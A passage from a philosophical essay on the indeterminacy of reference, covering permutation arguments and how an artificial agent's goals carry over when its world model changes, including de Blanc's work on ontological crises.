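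Someone then installs a position sensor, which gives the agent the new predicate "is within 10 km of me". The agent takes a picture when it accepts "London is within 10 km of me". If the interpreter forgets to apply *f* to the new predicate, this sentence is true under the interpreter's scheme when *Mount Everest* is within 10 km.

| The aircraft is over | Standard scheme | Exchanged scheme, including the new predicate | Exchanged scheme, new predicate left out | Does the agent take a picture? |
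|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | true | true | false | yes |
| Mount Everest | false | false | true | no |
| Paris | false | false | false | no |

The interpreter who left out the new predicate expects the agent to fly over London without taking a picture, and to take one over Mount Everest. A flight over London shows that the interpreter is wrong, but a flight over Paris doesn't, because all three schemes agree there.

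An unreliable sensor would take a little longer to expose the mistake. Suppose the sensor is right 95 per cent of the time, and over London the agent gets the reading "London is within 10 km of me". This reading has a probability of 0.95 under the standard scheme but only 0.05 under the partial permutation, under which it would be an error. It multiplies the odds in favour of the standard scheme by 19, and two such independent readings multiply them by 361.

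The interpreter could keep the partial permutation by claiming that the sensor is faulty and that the agent photographs London because it wrongly believes Mount Everest is nearby. But the sensor would have to be wrong nearly every time the aircraft flew over London or Mount Everest, and its errors would match what a working sensor would show if "London" referred to London. It is much easier to conclude that the sensor works and the interpreter has misread the new predicate.

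### The cost of extending the scheme

A defender of the exchanged scheme has to add an entry for every new word, but so does an interpreter who uses the standard scheme. The defender's additions are routine because one rule produces them all. That rule determines what "is within 10 km of me" applies to before the sensor gives its first reading. In contrast, each repair to "undetached rabbit part" was made to handle a particular sentence that had caused trouble.

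Another way of building a rival scheme does have a defect of this kind. Williams describes a method from the logician Leon Henkin that starts from any consistent theory instead of from a map. The interpreter can assign almost any objects to the names, then puts an object in a predicate's set when the theory requires it. This makes every sentence in the theory true, but in its basic form the method doesn't guarantee that sentences the agent accepts later will be true. If the agent looks outside and accepts "London is foggy" for the first time, the interpreter may have to change the set for "is foggy" to make the sentence true. An interpreter who only revises the sets after each observation can't predict the next one.

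The entries in an exchanged scheme are longer because they mention *f*, but an interpreter can shorten them by coining new words. Williams suggests "fruns" for the predicate that is true of the proxies of things that run. The entry for "runs" then has the same form as the standard one.

The exchanged scheme still depends on the standard one, because its defender decides what a new word refers to or is true of by working out the standard answer and then applying *f*. Williams describes rivals built this way as parasitic on an intended interpretation. An interpreter therefore has little practical reason to use the exchanged scheme, and the extra step adds a risk of mistakes. If the interpreter forgets to apply *f* to one word out of thousands, the result is a partial permutation, and the mistake may stay hidden until the agent acts on a sentence containing that word in a situation where the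 two interpretations differ.

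## Where no choice differs, is there still a reason to prefer one reading?

Some philosophers reject a compensated permutation even though they accept that it predicts everything an agent does. They want an account of reference to explain why people act as they do, or to make sense of how people reason, and they think the permuted account fails to do so.

### The cat on the other Earth

Jackman argues against Davidson's Permutation Principle by imagining a duplicate universe that matches ours atom for atom and includes an Earth-2 with its own Paris. The same events necessarily happen in both universes. An interpreter could take "Paris" to refer to the Paris on Earth-2 and adjust what the other words refer to accordingly. Every sentence about Paris would keep its truth condition, because nothing can happen in one Paris without also happening in the other.

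Suppose a man who has never heard of Earth-2 sees a cat on a mat and says so. Under the exchanged scheme, he is talking about a cat in another universe. Jackman considers how an interpreter might make sense of this.

1. The remark seems to come out of nowhere. The interpreter can explain it by saying that the man has just formed a belief about the cat on Earth-2.
2. This belief is even stranger than the remark, because it's hard to see why walking into this room would give him a belief about that one. The interpreter can answer that he *sees* the cat on Earth-2.
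3. The interpreter now has to explain how he can see something in another universe.

Each step moves the puzzle without solving it, and Jackman thinks desires make things worse. If the man bends down to stroke the cat in front of him, an interpreter using the swapped scheme has to say that he wants to stroke the other cat, and that even his thoughts about himself are about his double. The standard scheme gives a simple explanation that fits what scientists know about vision. Light from the cat enters the man's eyes, so he sees it and comes to believe that it is there. Swapping physical objects for numbers causes the same trouble, since no theory of perception explains how anyone could see a number.

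Jackman grants that an interpreter who attributes beliefs about Earth-2 could predict the man's behaviour just as well, but objects that prediction isn't enough. He calls a theory of truth "empirically adequate" if it gets the truth conditions of sentences right, and "psychologically adequate" if it also helps us understand the speaker. The Permutation Principle treats the two kinds of adequacy as the same.

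Quine would have said that our preference for the standard scheme is only a fact about us. Jackman replies that Quine and Davidson can't dismiss the preference so easily, because they hold that meaning is nothing more than what the best interpretation preserves. If interpreters find one scheme intelligible and its rival baffling, that helps make it the better interpretation. Someone who believes in facts about meaning that don't depend on interpretation could ignore our preferences. But that person could also say that one scheme is correct even though our evidence fails to show which, in which case there is no indeterminacy.

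### Can we exchange causes too?

Nothing on Earth-2 causes the man to say anything, so an obvious response is to require that words refer to things that cause people to use them. Davidson himself looked to causes when interpreting sentences such as "The coffee is ready".

Davidson and Putnam both replied that "cause" is one more word to reinterpret. If a critic says, "London causes people to talk about London," the interpreter reassigns "causes" along with "London", so the sentence is still true. Philosophers call Putnam's version the "just more theory" reply, because it treats a causal theory of reference as just more sentences to interpret.

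The reply shows that no *sentence* about causes can rule out the exchanged scheme. But a causal theorist can require the causal connection itself, rather than the truth of a sentence about it. Mount Everest doesn't cause Londoners to talk about fog, and reinterpreting the word "cause" won't change that. Williams agrees with David Lewis and others that the permutation argument fails against a causal theory of reference.

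Jackman instead holds that we take people to be talking about the things that cause their perceptions because this is how we make sense of them. He doesn't treat causation as something an interpreter adds independently to a theory of truth. An interpreter may therefore change what "cause" refers to only if people still make sense afterwards, and the man who sees a cat in another universe does not. Jackman also wonders whether a relation that can hold between people and numbers should still be called "causation".

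An interpreter could also exchange what "sees", "believes" and "light" refer to. Every sentence in the ordinary explanation of the man's behaviour would then be true under the exchanged scheme. But an interpreter who states in plain English what the scheme assigns to the man must still say that he sees a cat that sends him no light. So Jackman's objection depends on judging explanations by what they mean in the interpreter's own language. This is reasonable, because the interpreter has to understand the explanation to understand the man.

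### A tiger and its surface

Nimtz tries to limit the indeterminacy without adding anything to Quine and Davidson's view that only verbal behaviour determines reference. He argues that verbal behaviour already rules out most proxy functions.

Nimtz starts from the idea that some remarks are tied to the speaker's situation. A change in the weather will stop someone saying "It's raining", but not "Tigers are carnivores". Many remarks are also tied to one part of the situation. A tiger creeping up from behind won't prompt anyone to say "A tiger!", and a hiker who shouts it while running away is reacting to the region where the tiger is. Nimtz concludes that a proxy must be in the same situation and the same place as the original object. He adds that the things a predicate applies to should stay similar in kind, and that anything with causal powers needs a proxy with causal powers.

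| Proxy for a tiger | Nimtz's verdict |
|---|---|
| everything in the universe except the tiger | rejected, because it is never in the same situation as the tiger |
| the tiger's shadow | rejected, because it is in a different place |
| a whisker for one tiger, the tip of the nose for another | rejected, because the proxies differ in kind |
| the tiger's centre of gravity | rejected, because it doesn't cause anything |
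| the tiger's surface | allowed |

Quine and Davidson don't distinguish causes finely enough to separate a tiger from its surface, so the surface remains a possible referent of "tiger". Nimtz accepts that "tiger" may refer to tigers, their surfaces or their textures. But he thinks this makes reference slightly blurred, and doesn't show that there is no fact of the matter about it.

The first two requirements are open to doubt. If "tiger" applies to everything in the universe *except* a tiger, people still shout "A tiger!" when a tiger appears and stop when it leaves, because the sentence keeps its truth condition. Nimtz claims that if words referred to sequences of numbers, no remark would be tied to its situation. This is wrong by his own test, which is to find what change would stop the speaker making the remark. The claim is right only if a remark must be tied to a situation by the things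 its words refer to. Quine denied that, so Nimtz needs an extra premise about reference after all.

Evans proposed a related principle in "Identity and Predication", the essay that contains his objection about white rabbits. He held that a predicate applies to the things whose boundaries its users are sensitive to. Speakers accept "white rabbit" when white covers a whole rabbit, but not when it covers only a foot. They are sensitive to the rabbit's boundary, which is a reason to think that "rabbit" applies to rabbits and not to their parts.

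Evans's principle doesn't separate a tiger from its surface, because they have the same outer boundary. A theory of vision may not separate them either, because even if it shows that people, including infants who can't yet talk, track bounded objects, the light they respond to comes from the surfaces facing them. And a defender of a compensated permutation can accept every observation about when speakers say "white rabbit". To rule out the permutation, Evans's principle has to be a requirement on what words refer to, just as the causal connection was.

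### Natural properties

Lewis proposed a different kind of requirement, that some properties are more natural than others and so are better candidates for reference. Being green is fairly natural, much more so than being "grue", which means being green before a certain date and blue after it. Lewis thought this difference is objective and doesn't depend on which properties people find easy to think about.

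Williams explains the proposal by comparing it with Lewis's account of scientific laws. Suppose two theories of physics fit everything that ever happens, but one contains an extra law about how atoms would behave if they travelled faster than light. No atom ever does, so the facts about actual atoms can't settle whether the extra law holds. Lewis held that the true laws are those of the best theory, which balances fit with the facts against simplicity and strength. The extra law complicates a theory without predicting any more events, so the theory without it is better.

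We can make any theory look simple by inventing a word for it. If "P" means "such that the whole of this theory is true", the theory shrinks to "Something is P". Lewis therefore compared theories only after writing them out in terms of the most basic physical properties. A property is more natural if its definition in those terms is shorter. Cats and puddles need long definitions, but a random collection of objects needs a far longer one.

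The same standard applies to theories of what words refer to. Suppose the shortest definition of what "runs" applies to under the standard scheme has *n* symbols. The obvious definition under the exchanged scheme adds the map *f*, so it has at least *n* + 1 symbols. As far as anyone can tell, then, the standard scheme is simpler, and on Lewis's view that makes it the correct one.

Williams thinks this is a good answer to the permutation argument but not a guarantee, because a permuted scheme might have an equally short definition that nobody has noticed. He also gives examples in which the objects themselves are symmetrical. In the complex numbers, exchanging *i* and −*i* leaves all the arithmetic the same, so neither scheme is simpler. Williams doesn't find an occasional case like this very troubling.

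Williams's main criticism concerns rival schemes built by Henkin's method instead of by a permutation. He illustrates the method with a tiny theory that consists of two sentences, "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog." The method adds a name for each thing, such as "Fido" for the dog and "Betsy" for the other. The interpreter can then let "Fido" refer to 0 and "Betsy" to 1, and let "dog" apply only to 0. Both sentences are still true, although the theory is now about numbers.

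This scheme doesn't inherit the standard scheme's complexity, because its builder never used the standard scheme. We have no general reason to think it is more complicated than the standard one, and it could be simpler. Defining a dog in terms of fundamental particles would take an enormous number of symbols, while defining the number 0 takes very few. Williams concludes that if the world is complex enough and our language simple enough, Lewis's proposal could make our words refer determinately to the wrong things.

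Williams aims this criticism at one version of Lewis's view, in which an interpretation only has to make true a large set of sentences that everyone accepts. The criticism has less force if the interpretation must also predict choices. Under the number scheme, "Fido is a dog" is true whatever happens to Fido, so an interpreter using that scheme would badly misjudge a bet on the sentence. To threaten the version of Lewis's view that matters for choice, a critic would need a scheme that is simpler than the standard one and gets truth conditions right in every possible situation.

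### Sally's reason for eating a sandwich

Even if causes or natural properties make "London" refer to London, we can still ask why that matters. Gamester and Williams (2022), in *Radical parochialism about reference*, imagine a people called the Permutes, who use "refers" for the relation between a name and the proxy of what we say it refers to. London's proxy is Mount Everest, so the Permutes say that "London" refers to Mount Everest, and in their language they are right. Our disagreement with them may be no deeper than one between people who measure a table in feet and get 6.6 and people who measure it in metres and get 2.

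Gamester and Williams would find this conclusion shocking. They argue that whether we can avoid it depends on what we want from talk about reference, especially the reference of people's thoughts.

If we only want to predict behaviour, the Permutes miss nothing. When Sally intends to trip Sue up, the Permutes describe the intention differently, but they too predict that Sue will end up on the ground. If we also want to explain behaviour, whether our account is better than theirs depends on what makes an explanation good. Someone who thinks simplicity is objective, as Lewis did, can say that our account explains more than the Permutes' does, but someone who thinks simple theories are just those we find easy to use can say only that we are used to ours.

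The Permutes do worse if we want to know a person's *reasons*. Suppose Sally eats a sandwich because she believes it is delicious, and *f* swaps the sandwich with the Eiffel Tower. On the permuted reading, she eats it because she believes that the Eiffel Tower is the proxy of something delicious. That fact about the Eiffel Tower is not a reason to eat a sandwich, even though the two beliefs are true in exactly the same circumstances.

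The argument assumes that two facts can differ as reasons even if neither could hold without the other. Gamester and Williams support this with simpler examples. The fact that a sandwich is delicious is a reason to eat it, but the fact that it is "either delicious, or delicious and poisonous" is not, although both are true in exactly the same circumstances. Similarly, a mother may have a special reason to save a drowning child because he is *her* child, and she would not have that reason because of an equivalent fact about two strangers. A philosopher who rejects the assumption would say that the fact about the Eiffel Tower is Sally's reason for eating the sandwich, described in an odd way.

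Sally eats the sandwich on every reading, but the readings differ on whether she had a good reason to. This difference matters when we praise or blame people, and when we ask whether they acted for the reason they gave.

### Acting on an old note

Some schemes use different permutations at different times, like the one that switches "London" between London and Paris. In *The price of inscrutability*, Williams argues that if permutation arguments work at all, they work for these changing schemes too. There would then be no fact of the matter about whether a word keeps its reference from one moment to the next, and Williams thinks this would undermine our reasoning.

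Reasoning takes time, which causes a problem for arguments that use words such as "now". "It is now five o'clock, so it is now five o'clock" has a valid form, but if someone pauses for an hour in the middle, the premise can be true and the conclusion false. The philosopher David Kaplan called a form of argument valid if the conclusion is true in every *context* in which the premises are true, where a context includes the time and the speaker. The argument about five o'clock is valid by this definition, but a true premise doesn't guarantee a true conclusion when the two belong to different contexts.

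Williams therefore adds a second condition for good reasoning, that no word changes its reference between premise and conclusion. He uses this condition to argue against radical indeterminacy.

1. Some of the reasoning people actually do is definitely good.
2. Reasoning is definitely good only if its words definitely keep their reference throughout.
3. If reference is as indeterminate as the permutation arguments suggest, no word definitely keeps its reference.
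4. So reference is not that indeterminate.

Suppose an agent has a blue tin and a red tin. On Monday it sees someone put a key in the blue tin and writes a note: "The key is in the blue tin." On Tuesday it needs the key and reads the note. Nobody has moved anything. An interpreter swaps which tin each of the agent's words refers to on Monday, then returns to the standard scheme at midnight.

| Interpretation of the note | "The blue tin" refers to | "Is in" is true of the key and that tin when | The agent should open |
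|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's scheme | the red tin | the key is in the blue tin | the blue tin |
| Tuesday's scheme | the blue tin | the key is in the blue tin | the blue tin |
| Monday's name with Tuesday's verb | the red tin | the key is in the red tin | the red tin |

The name changed its reference overnight, but the agent opens the blue tin, as the interpreter expects. An interpreter predicts wrongly only if they update the verb but not the name.

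A change in a sentence's truth condition, by contrast, can change what the agent does. If the agent writes "The plumber is coming tomorrow" on Monday and reads the note on Tuesday as if it had been written that day, it will wait at home on Wednesday and miss the plumber. "Tomorrow" now refers to Wednesday instead of Tuesday, and no other word in the note changes its reference to compensate.

In the case of the key, then, only the justification is in question. Williams would say that the agent can't rely on the form of its reasoning, because "the blue tin" may not refer to the same thing on both days. A defender of the permutation can answer that the whole sentence keeps its truth condition overnight, and that this is enough. If the premises were true on Monday and nothing has moved, the same sentences are true on Tuesday, so by Kaplan's definition a conclusion drawn from them on Tuesday is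 also true. Williams himself appeals to whole sentences when he explains why unchanging words preserve truth. He argues that if the words keep their meanings, the conclusion keeps its truth condition, so a change of context alone can't make it false.

Williams could reply that people know their sentences keep their truth conditions only because they know their words keep their meanings. The defender would then need another account of how people know that the truth conditions stay the same. This problem is smaller than the one Williams raises, because the agent's reasoning will still never lead it from truth to falsehood.

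Timothy Williamson offered another solution. Beliefs last, so on Tuesday the agent can believe the premise and the conclusion at the same moment, with no change of context between them. Williams objects that we also judge spoken and written reasoning, such as the agent's note. He adds that context can change for reasons other than time. He invents the word "blig", which refers to the Taj Mahal in a simple sentence but to the main connective, such as "and", in a compound sentence. The simple sentence "Blig is the Taj Mahal" is therefore true, but joining it to a copy of itself with "and" produces a false sentence, even if someone believes both at once.

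Williams doesn't think his argument settles whether "rabbit" applies to rabbits, rabbit stages or undetached rabbit parts. Appealing to Lewis's natural properties could rule out the wilder schemes and still leave all three readings open. The same standard would probably rule out a scheme in which "rabbit" applies to stages today and parts tomorrow, because a rule that switches is more complicated than one that doesn't. The word would then keep the same reference over time, even if nothing settled which of the three it was.

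### An agent that cares only about what is nearby

People ordinarily suppose that they can think about distant galaxies as well as nearby cats and shoes. In *Representational Scepticism*, Williams (2016) raises a puzzle about this, which he calls the bubble puzzle. An agent's actions fit beliefs and desires about the wider world, but they also fit beliefs and desires about only its immediate surroundings.

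An agent can post a parcel of medicine to its sister abroad but will never learn whether it arrives. The agent values the parcel's arrival at 10 and the trip to the postbox at −2. If the agent thinks the parcel has a 0.8 chance of arriving, posting it is worth (0.8 × 10) − 2 = 6, so the agent posts it.

On the bubble reading, the agent assigns a value of 8 to dropping the parcel into the postbox and doesn't care about its sister. The trip still subtracts 2, so posting is again worth 6.

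Suppose the agent first hears on the radio that postal workers in its sister's country are on strike, so the chance of arrival falls to 0.1. Posting the parcel is now worth (0.1 × 10) − 2 = −1, and the agent stays at home. The bubble reading can match this too. On that reading, the agent values posting a parcel at only 1 if it has just heard that sort of sound from the radio.

This works in general. Call everything that ever happens within the agent's reach, including what it does and hears, its *local history*.

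1. For each local history, take all the ways the rest of the world might be, and work out their average value, using the agent's original probabilities and values.
2. On the bubble reading, let this average be the value of the local history itself.
3. Keep the original probability that each option leads to each local history.
4. Averaging within each local history, and then across all of them, gives the same result as averaging over every possible situation at once. So every option has the same expected utility as before.

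New evidence doesn't upset this, because anything the agent learns is already part of its local history.

The bubble reading changes the circumstances in which the agent's goals are fulfilled, so it is not a permutation. If the parcel burns in a warehouse, the agent's goal fails under both the standard scheme and any compensated permutation of it, but on the bubble reading the agent got what it wanted at the postbox. The interpreter has changed the agent's beliefs and desires and adjusted their values so that the choices stay the same. The proof that permutations preserve truth conditions therefore doesn't support the bubble reading.

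The objections to permutations also work differently here. A causal requirement that rules out cats on Earth-2 doesn't rule out the bubble reading, because the postbox and the radio affect the agent's senses. Gamester and Williams's point about reasons is a stronger objection to that reading. A strike abroad is a good reason not to post medicine, because the recipient won't get it. But if the agent cares only about dropping the parcel into the postbox, a sound from the radio is not a good reason to care less about doing so.

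## Can a change of world model make the choice of reading matter?

Two readings of a goal can lead to the same choices for years and then to different choices when the agent replaces its world model. An agent's world model consists of the states, dynamics and expected observations it uses to make predictions. The new model may have two quantities that the old model covered with a single word, or the old goal may fit the new model equally well in two ways. A compensated permutation causes neither problem, because the interpreter adjusts the goal along with everything else.

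### Heavier on the Moon

Hartry Field's paper *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* gives a simple example of a phrase that splits. Before Newton, people who called one thing "heavier than" another didn't distinguish mass, roughly the amount of matter in a thing, from weight, the pull of gravity on it. On the Earth's surface, the thing with more mass almost always also has more weight, so little in the way people used the phrase could settle which relation it stood for. Field concludes that the phrase "sort of stood for" both relations without determinately standing for either.

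Many sentences are true on both readings. A 10 kg rock is heavier than a 5 kg rock next to it, whether "heavier than" stands for having more mass or for being pulled harder by gravity. But if the 10 kg rock is on the Moon and the 5 kg rock is on Earth, gravity pulls on the first with a force of about 16 newtons and on the second with about 49. Field thinks there is no fact of the matter about which rock is "heavier" in the pre-Newtonian sense.

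An agent ordered to fetch the heavier of two rocks makes the same choice whether "heavier" means greater mass or greater weight, as long as both rocks are on Earth. If one rock is on the Moon, the agent may have to know which meaning is intended.

### Newton's "mass"

Field had earlier made the same kind of argument about Newton's own word "mass", in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Einstein's theory of relativity has two quantities where Newton's had one. Proper mass, also known as rest mass, stays the same however fast a body moves. Relativistic mass is a body's momentum divided by its velocity, and it grows with speed *v*:

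relativistic mass = *γ* × proper mass, where *γ* = 1 / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²) and *c* is the speed of light

Newtonians believed that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed, and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. If relativity is right, no quantity fits both beliefs. Proper mass fits the belief about speed, and relativistic mass fits the belief about momentum. According to the summary in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field held that the Newtonians' word "mass" partially referred to both quantities and determinately referred to neither.

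Reading "mass" as relativistic mass does not preserve the rest of Newton's mechanics. The physics blog Of Particular Significance points out that force still does not equal mass times acceleration in general. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, a body's relativistic mass is 1.25 times its proper mass, but speeding it up further takes about 1.95 times the force that would give it the same acceleration from rest. Someone who thinks of mass as resistance to a push could treat this resistance as a third candidate for what "mass" refers to.

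### An agent told to increase mass

Suppose an agent is told to increase the mass of a 1,000 kg space probe as much as it can. It can bolt a 100 kg plate to the probe, or it can use a laser on Earth to push the probe to a higher speed without burning fuel. It has time for only one of these.

As long as the agent is certain of Newton's theory, it makes no difference whether "mass" refers to a moving body's mass at rest or to its momentum divided by its velocity. Under the theory, the two are always equal. The agent therefore gives no probability to situations in which they differ, and every plan has the same expected utility on both readings.

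Once the agent accepts relativity, the plans have the following results, as measured from Earth.

| Plan | Proper mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the probe alone | 1,000 kg | 1,000 kg |
| Push it to 300 m/s | 1,000 kg | 1,000 kg and half a microgram |
| Bolt on the plate | 1,100 kg | 1,100 kg |
| Push it to 0.6 of light speed | 1,000 kg | 1,250 kg |

At 300 m/s, about the top speed of an airliner, the two quantities differ by about 5 parts in 10¹³. If the laser can't produce a higher speed, the agent bolts on the plate under either reading. At 0.6 of light speed, the quantities differ by a factor of 1.25, so the agent bolts on the plate if "mass" means proper mass and fires the laser if it means relativistic mass. Even the half-microgram difference at 300 m/s could matter to an agent with no plate and no other goals, because it has a reason to switch on the laser only if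 "mass" means relativistic mass.

Relativistic mass also depends on who measures it. An agent told to increase the mass of the Earth could fly away in a ship at 0.6 times the speed of light. Measured from the ship, the planet would have 1.25 times its former mass. The agent needs to know whose measurement counts, which a Newtonian would have had no reason to specify.

An agent that cares about proper mass may still have a reason to accelerate things, if it measures the proper mass of a whole system instead of adding up the proper masses of its parts. Suppose 1 kg of particles circulates inside a sealed, stationary ring. If the agent speeds the particles up to 0.6 of light speed, their individual proper masses still add up to 1 kg, but the proper mass of the ring and its contents as a whole rises by a quarter of a kilogram, because it includes the particles' kinetic energy.

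The two readings of "mass" are not permutations of each other, because a compensated permutation would preserve a sentence's truth value. "The probe gained mass when the laser pushed it" is true if "mass" refers to relativistic mass and false if it refers to proper mass. An interpreter could start from either reading and then swap the probe with the Moon throughout the agent's language. The swap wouldn't affect what the agent does, but the choice of reading would.

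### Who decides what the old word meant?

Some philosophers thought that "mass" changed its reference. Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, quotes Thomas Kuhn's claim that Einstein's concepts have different physical referents from Newton's, since Newtonian mass is conserved while Einstein's is convertible with energy. Paul Feyerabend stressed that classical mass belongs to a body by itself, whereas relativistic mass is relational. On their view, the agent's original orders don't refer to anything in the new theory.

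Norton replies that a word can keep its reference through a large change of theory if there is no better candidate nearby. Someone who weighs a bag of 5 g coins and gets 51 g concludes that it holds ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. Norton argues that Kuhn's example fails if the possible referents of "mass" are as widely spaced as whole numbers. This is a good reply to the claim that nothing corresponds to the old word, but it helps the agent with the laser less, because that agent has two candidates that are almost indistinguishable at low speeds.

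*Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth* (2011) takes a more formal approach to the same dispute. It presents a theorem that if an old theory and a later one both succeed in some area, then under certain conditions the parts of the old theory responsible for its success there correspond to parts of the later one. Its examples include classical and relativistic mass. The correspondence holds only where the old theory worked, so it could guide the agent at 300 m/s, where the agent hardly needs guidance, but not at 0.6 of light speed.

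Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, explains why studying Newtonian usage more closely won't settle what "mass" refers to. He holds that a theoretical term refers to whatever satisfies the assumptions that define it, and that usage doesn't settle exactly which assumptions those are. Usually this is harmless, because the same thing satisfies both the shortest reasonable list of assumptions and the longest. "Mass" is an exception, because both proper and relativistic mass satisfy the original Newtonian definition of mass as proportional to the amount of matter. Scientists therefore need a further criterion to choose between them. Papineau doubts there is any objective reason to prefer one refinement of the definition to another, and regards the choice as a decision about how to use a word.

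Papineau also describes terms whose definitions turn out to include conditions that nothing meets. Scientists once thought that both caloric and electricity were fluids that flowed between bodies, and later discovered that neither was. They kept using the word "electricity" but concluded that caloric didn't exist. Papineau suspects that this difference had more to do with how the innovators wanted to present themselves than with the evidence. An agent told to put more caloric into a room might therefore either turn on the heating or report that the task is impossible.

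Physicists can choose between the two definitions of mass for convenience, since they can rewrite the equations to suit either one and still predict the same measurements. Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, reports that the use of relativistic mass had declined over the previous fifteen years, and that those who prefer proper mass just call it "mass". The debate was partly about which definition would confuse beginners less. An agent that followed the new usage would bolt on the plate for a reason unrelated to what anyone in 1700 wanted.

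The agent's designers also can't list the possible readings in advance. A Newtonian had no reason to ask which of two quantities "mass" referred to, because Newton's theory doesn't distinguish them. Field suspects the same is true of some terms in current physics, such as "the Ricci tensor", which describes the curvature of space-time and may not make sense at very small scales.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

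People can decide whether they care about proper or relativistic mass. An artificial agent that replaces its own model would need a procedure to make such a choice, and de Blanc (2011) proposed one in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

De Blanc assumes that the agent's designers express its goal as a utility function, which gives a number to every state in a model they understand. If the agent then adopts a more accurate model with different states, the utility function no longer applies. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent taught classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which depends on how atoms move. In a quantum model, atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all.

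The agent could avoid the crisis by caring only about its own sensor readings, since every model it adopts must predict those. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders want the agent to change its environment, and the readings are only a proxy for that.

He works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. Both the new state and the observation can be partly random. The possible actions and observations stay the same when the model changes, because they belong to the agent's body.

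To translate the goal, de Blanc looks for a map *φ* that takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to several with different probabilities. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to. He also looks for a second map from the old model back to the new. He wants the pair of maps to depend only on the models' structure, not on the states' labels, and to be as close as possible to a perfect one-to-one match.

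To score a pair of maps, de Blanc tests how well each model can stand in for the other.

1. Take a new state, map it to the old model, perform an action there and map the result back. Compare this with what the new model predicts for the same action.
2. Do the same in the other direction, using the new model to predict what happens in the old one.
3. Map each new state to the old model and compare the observations that the two models predict. Then map each old state to the new model and do the same.
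4. Add up the mismatches for all the states and actions, and choose the pair of maps with the lowest total.

The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the outcomes really have probabilities *p* and the prediction gives them probabilities *q*, the divergence is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all the outcomes. It is zero for a perfect prediction and infinite for one that rules out something that can happen. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. (The printed formula includes an extra map in the comparison of observations, so the sizes of its matrices don't match. Step 3 follows de Blanc's description in words.)

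### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and stays put if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

Starting from random values, de Blanc's program improved the maps step by step. The best of ten runs gave the following translation.

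| New cell | Old cell | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about a half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent therefore goes to the right end of the longer corridor, which is what de Blanc thought it should do. He could just about imagine someone preferring the fourth cell, one step short of the end, because the corridor was longer than expected.

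The method is less reliable for cells in the middle. Mapping the third new cell to the old model and back returns the agent to the same cell only 28 per cent of the time. This is harmless when the only valuable cell is at the end. But if the goal had been to stand in the third of the four old cells, the fourth new cell would have a utility of 1 and the third about 0.5, so the agent would stand in the fourth. That would be wrong if its builders had chosen the third cell because it was two steps from a door on the left. The method is based only on how the states fit together, not on anyone's reasons for valuing them. De Blanc describes it as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

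The method never matches left with right, even though it ignores the cells' labels. A map that reversed the corridor would match the new left end with the old right end. The old model would then predict that the agent sees the right end, while the new model predicts that it sees the left. The divergence between these predictions is infinite, so the method rejects the reversed map.

Painting both ends the same colour wouldn't change this. If the agent tries to move left from the left end of the new corridor, it stays where it is. The reversed map matches that cell with the old right end, where moving left takes the agent to another cell. To reverse the corridor without a mismatch, one would also have to exchange the actions "left" and "right", and the agent's body fixes those.

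### Two rooms that looked alike

The next example is not de Blanc's. Suppose the old model has two rooms, 1 and 2, and the agent can stay or switch rooms. At every step it sees a red or a blue light, each with 50 per cent probability in both rooms. The utility function assigns 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2.

If the agent doesn't know where it started, it can never learn from the lights which room it is in. Staying and switching are always worth 0.5 each. So while the agent believes this model, its actions can't show whether it wants room 1 or room 2.

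The agent then learns that the rooms differ. In the new model, room A shows red 80 per cent of the time and room B 20 per cent. The actions work as before. One possible map matches A with 1 and B with 2, and another matches A with 2 and B with 1.

The only mismatch is in the lights. Both maps fit the actions perfectly, because staying keeps the agent in the same room and switching moves it to the other, whatever the rooms are called.

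| Comparison | Divergence for each room | Both rooms |
|---|---|---|
| New model's lights, as predicted by the old model | 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193 | 0.385 |
| Old model's lights, as predicted by the new model | 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223 | 0.446 |

The total is about 0.83 nats for each map, since a prediction of 50 per cent is equally far from 80 per cent red and 80 per cent blue.

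Suppose the agent had no idea which room it was in and now sees a red light. The probability that it is in room A is then 0.8.

| Map | Room with a utility of 1 | Value of staying | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with 1, B with 2 | A | 0.8 | 0.2 | stay |
| A with 2, B with 1 | B | 0.2 | 0.8 | switch |

Blending the maps doesn't solve the problem. If each new room maps to both old rooms with equal probability, and vice versa, the score rises to about 5.9 nats, because the agent loses track of what staying and switching do. Both new rooms also have a utility of 0.5, so the agent has no reason to do anything.

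A slight difference between the old rooms would have broken the tie. If the old model had said that room 1 shows red 51 per cent of the time and room 2 shows red 49 per cent of the time, matching A with 1 would score 0.78 and matching A with 2 would score 0.88, so the method would clearly favour the first map. But if the agent had estimated those percentages from a few hundred lights, the difference could easily be noise, and everything the agent did afterwards would depend on it.

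### Why the tie occurs

A symmetry of a model is a relabelling of its states that leaves the dynamics and the predicted observations unchanged. The old model of the two rooms has a symmetry that exchanges the labels 1 and 2. Any symmetry *σ* of an old model produces ties like the one in this example.

1. Take any map *φ* from the new model to the old one, together with its return map.
2. Make a rival pair by applying *σ* after *φ*, and undoing *σ* before the return map.
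3. When the old model stands in for the new one, the agent relabels the states, predicts what happens, and then undoes the relabelling. Because the relabelling doesn't affect the old model's predictions, the result is the same as before.
4. When the new model stands in for the old one, the same comparisons occur in a different order, so their sum is unchanged.
5. Both pairs therefore have the same score.

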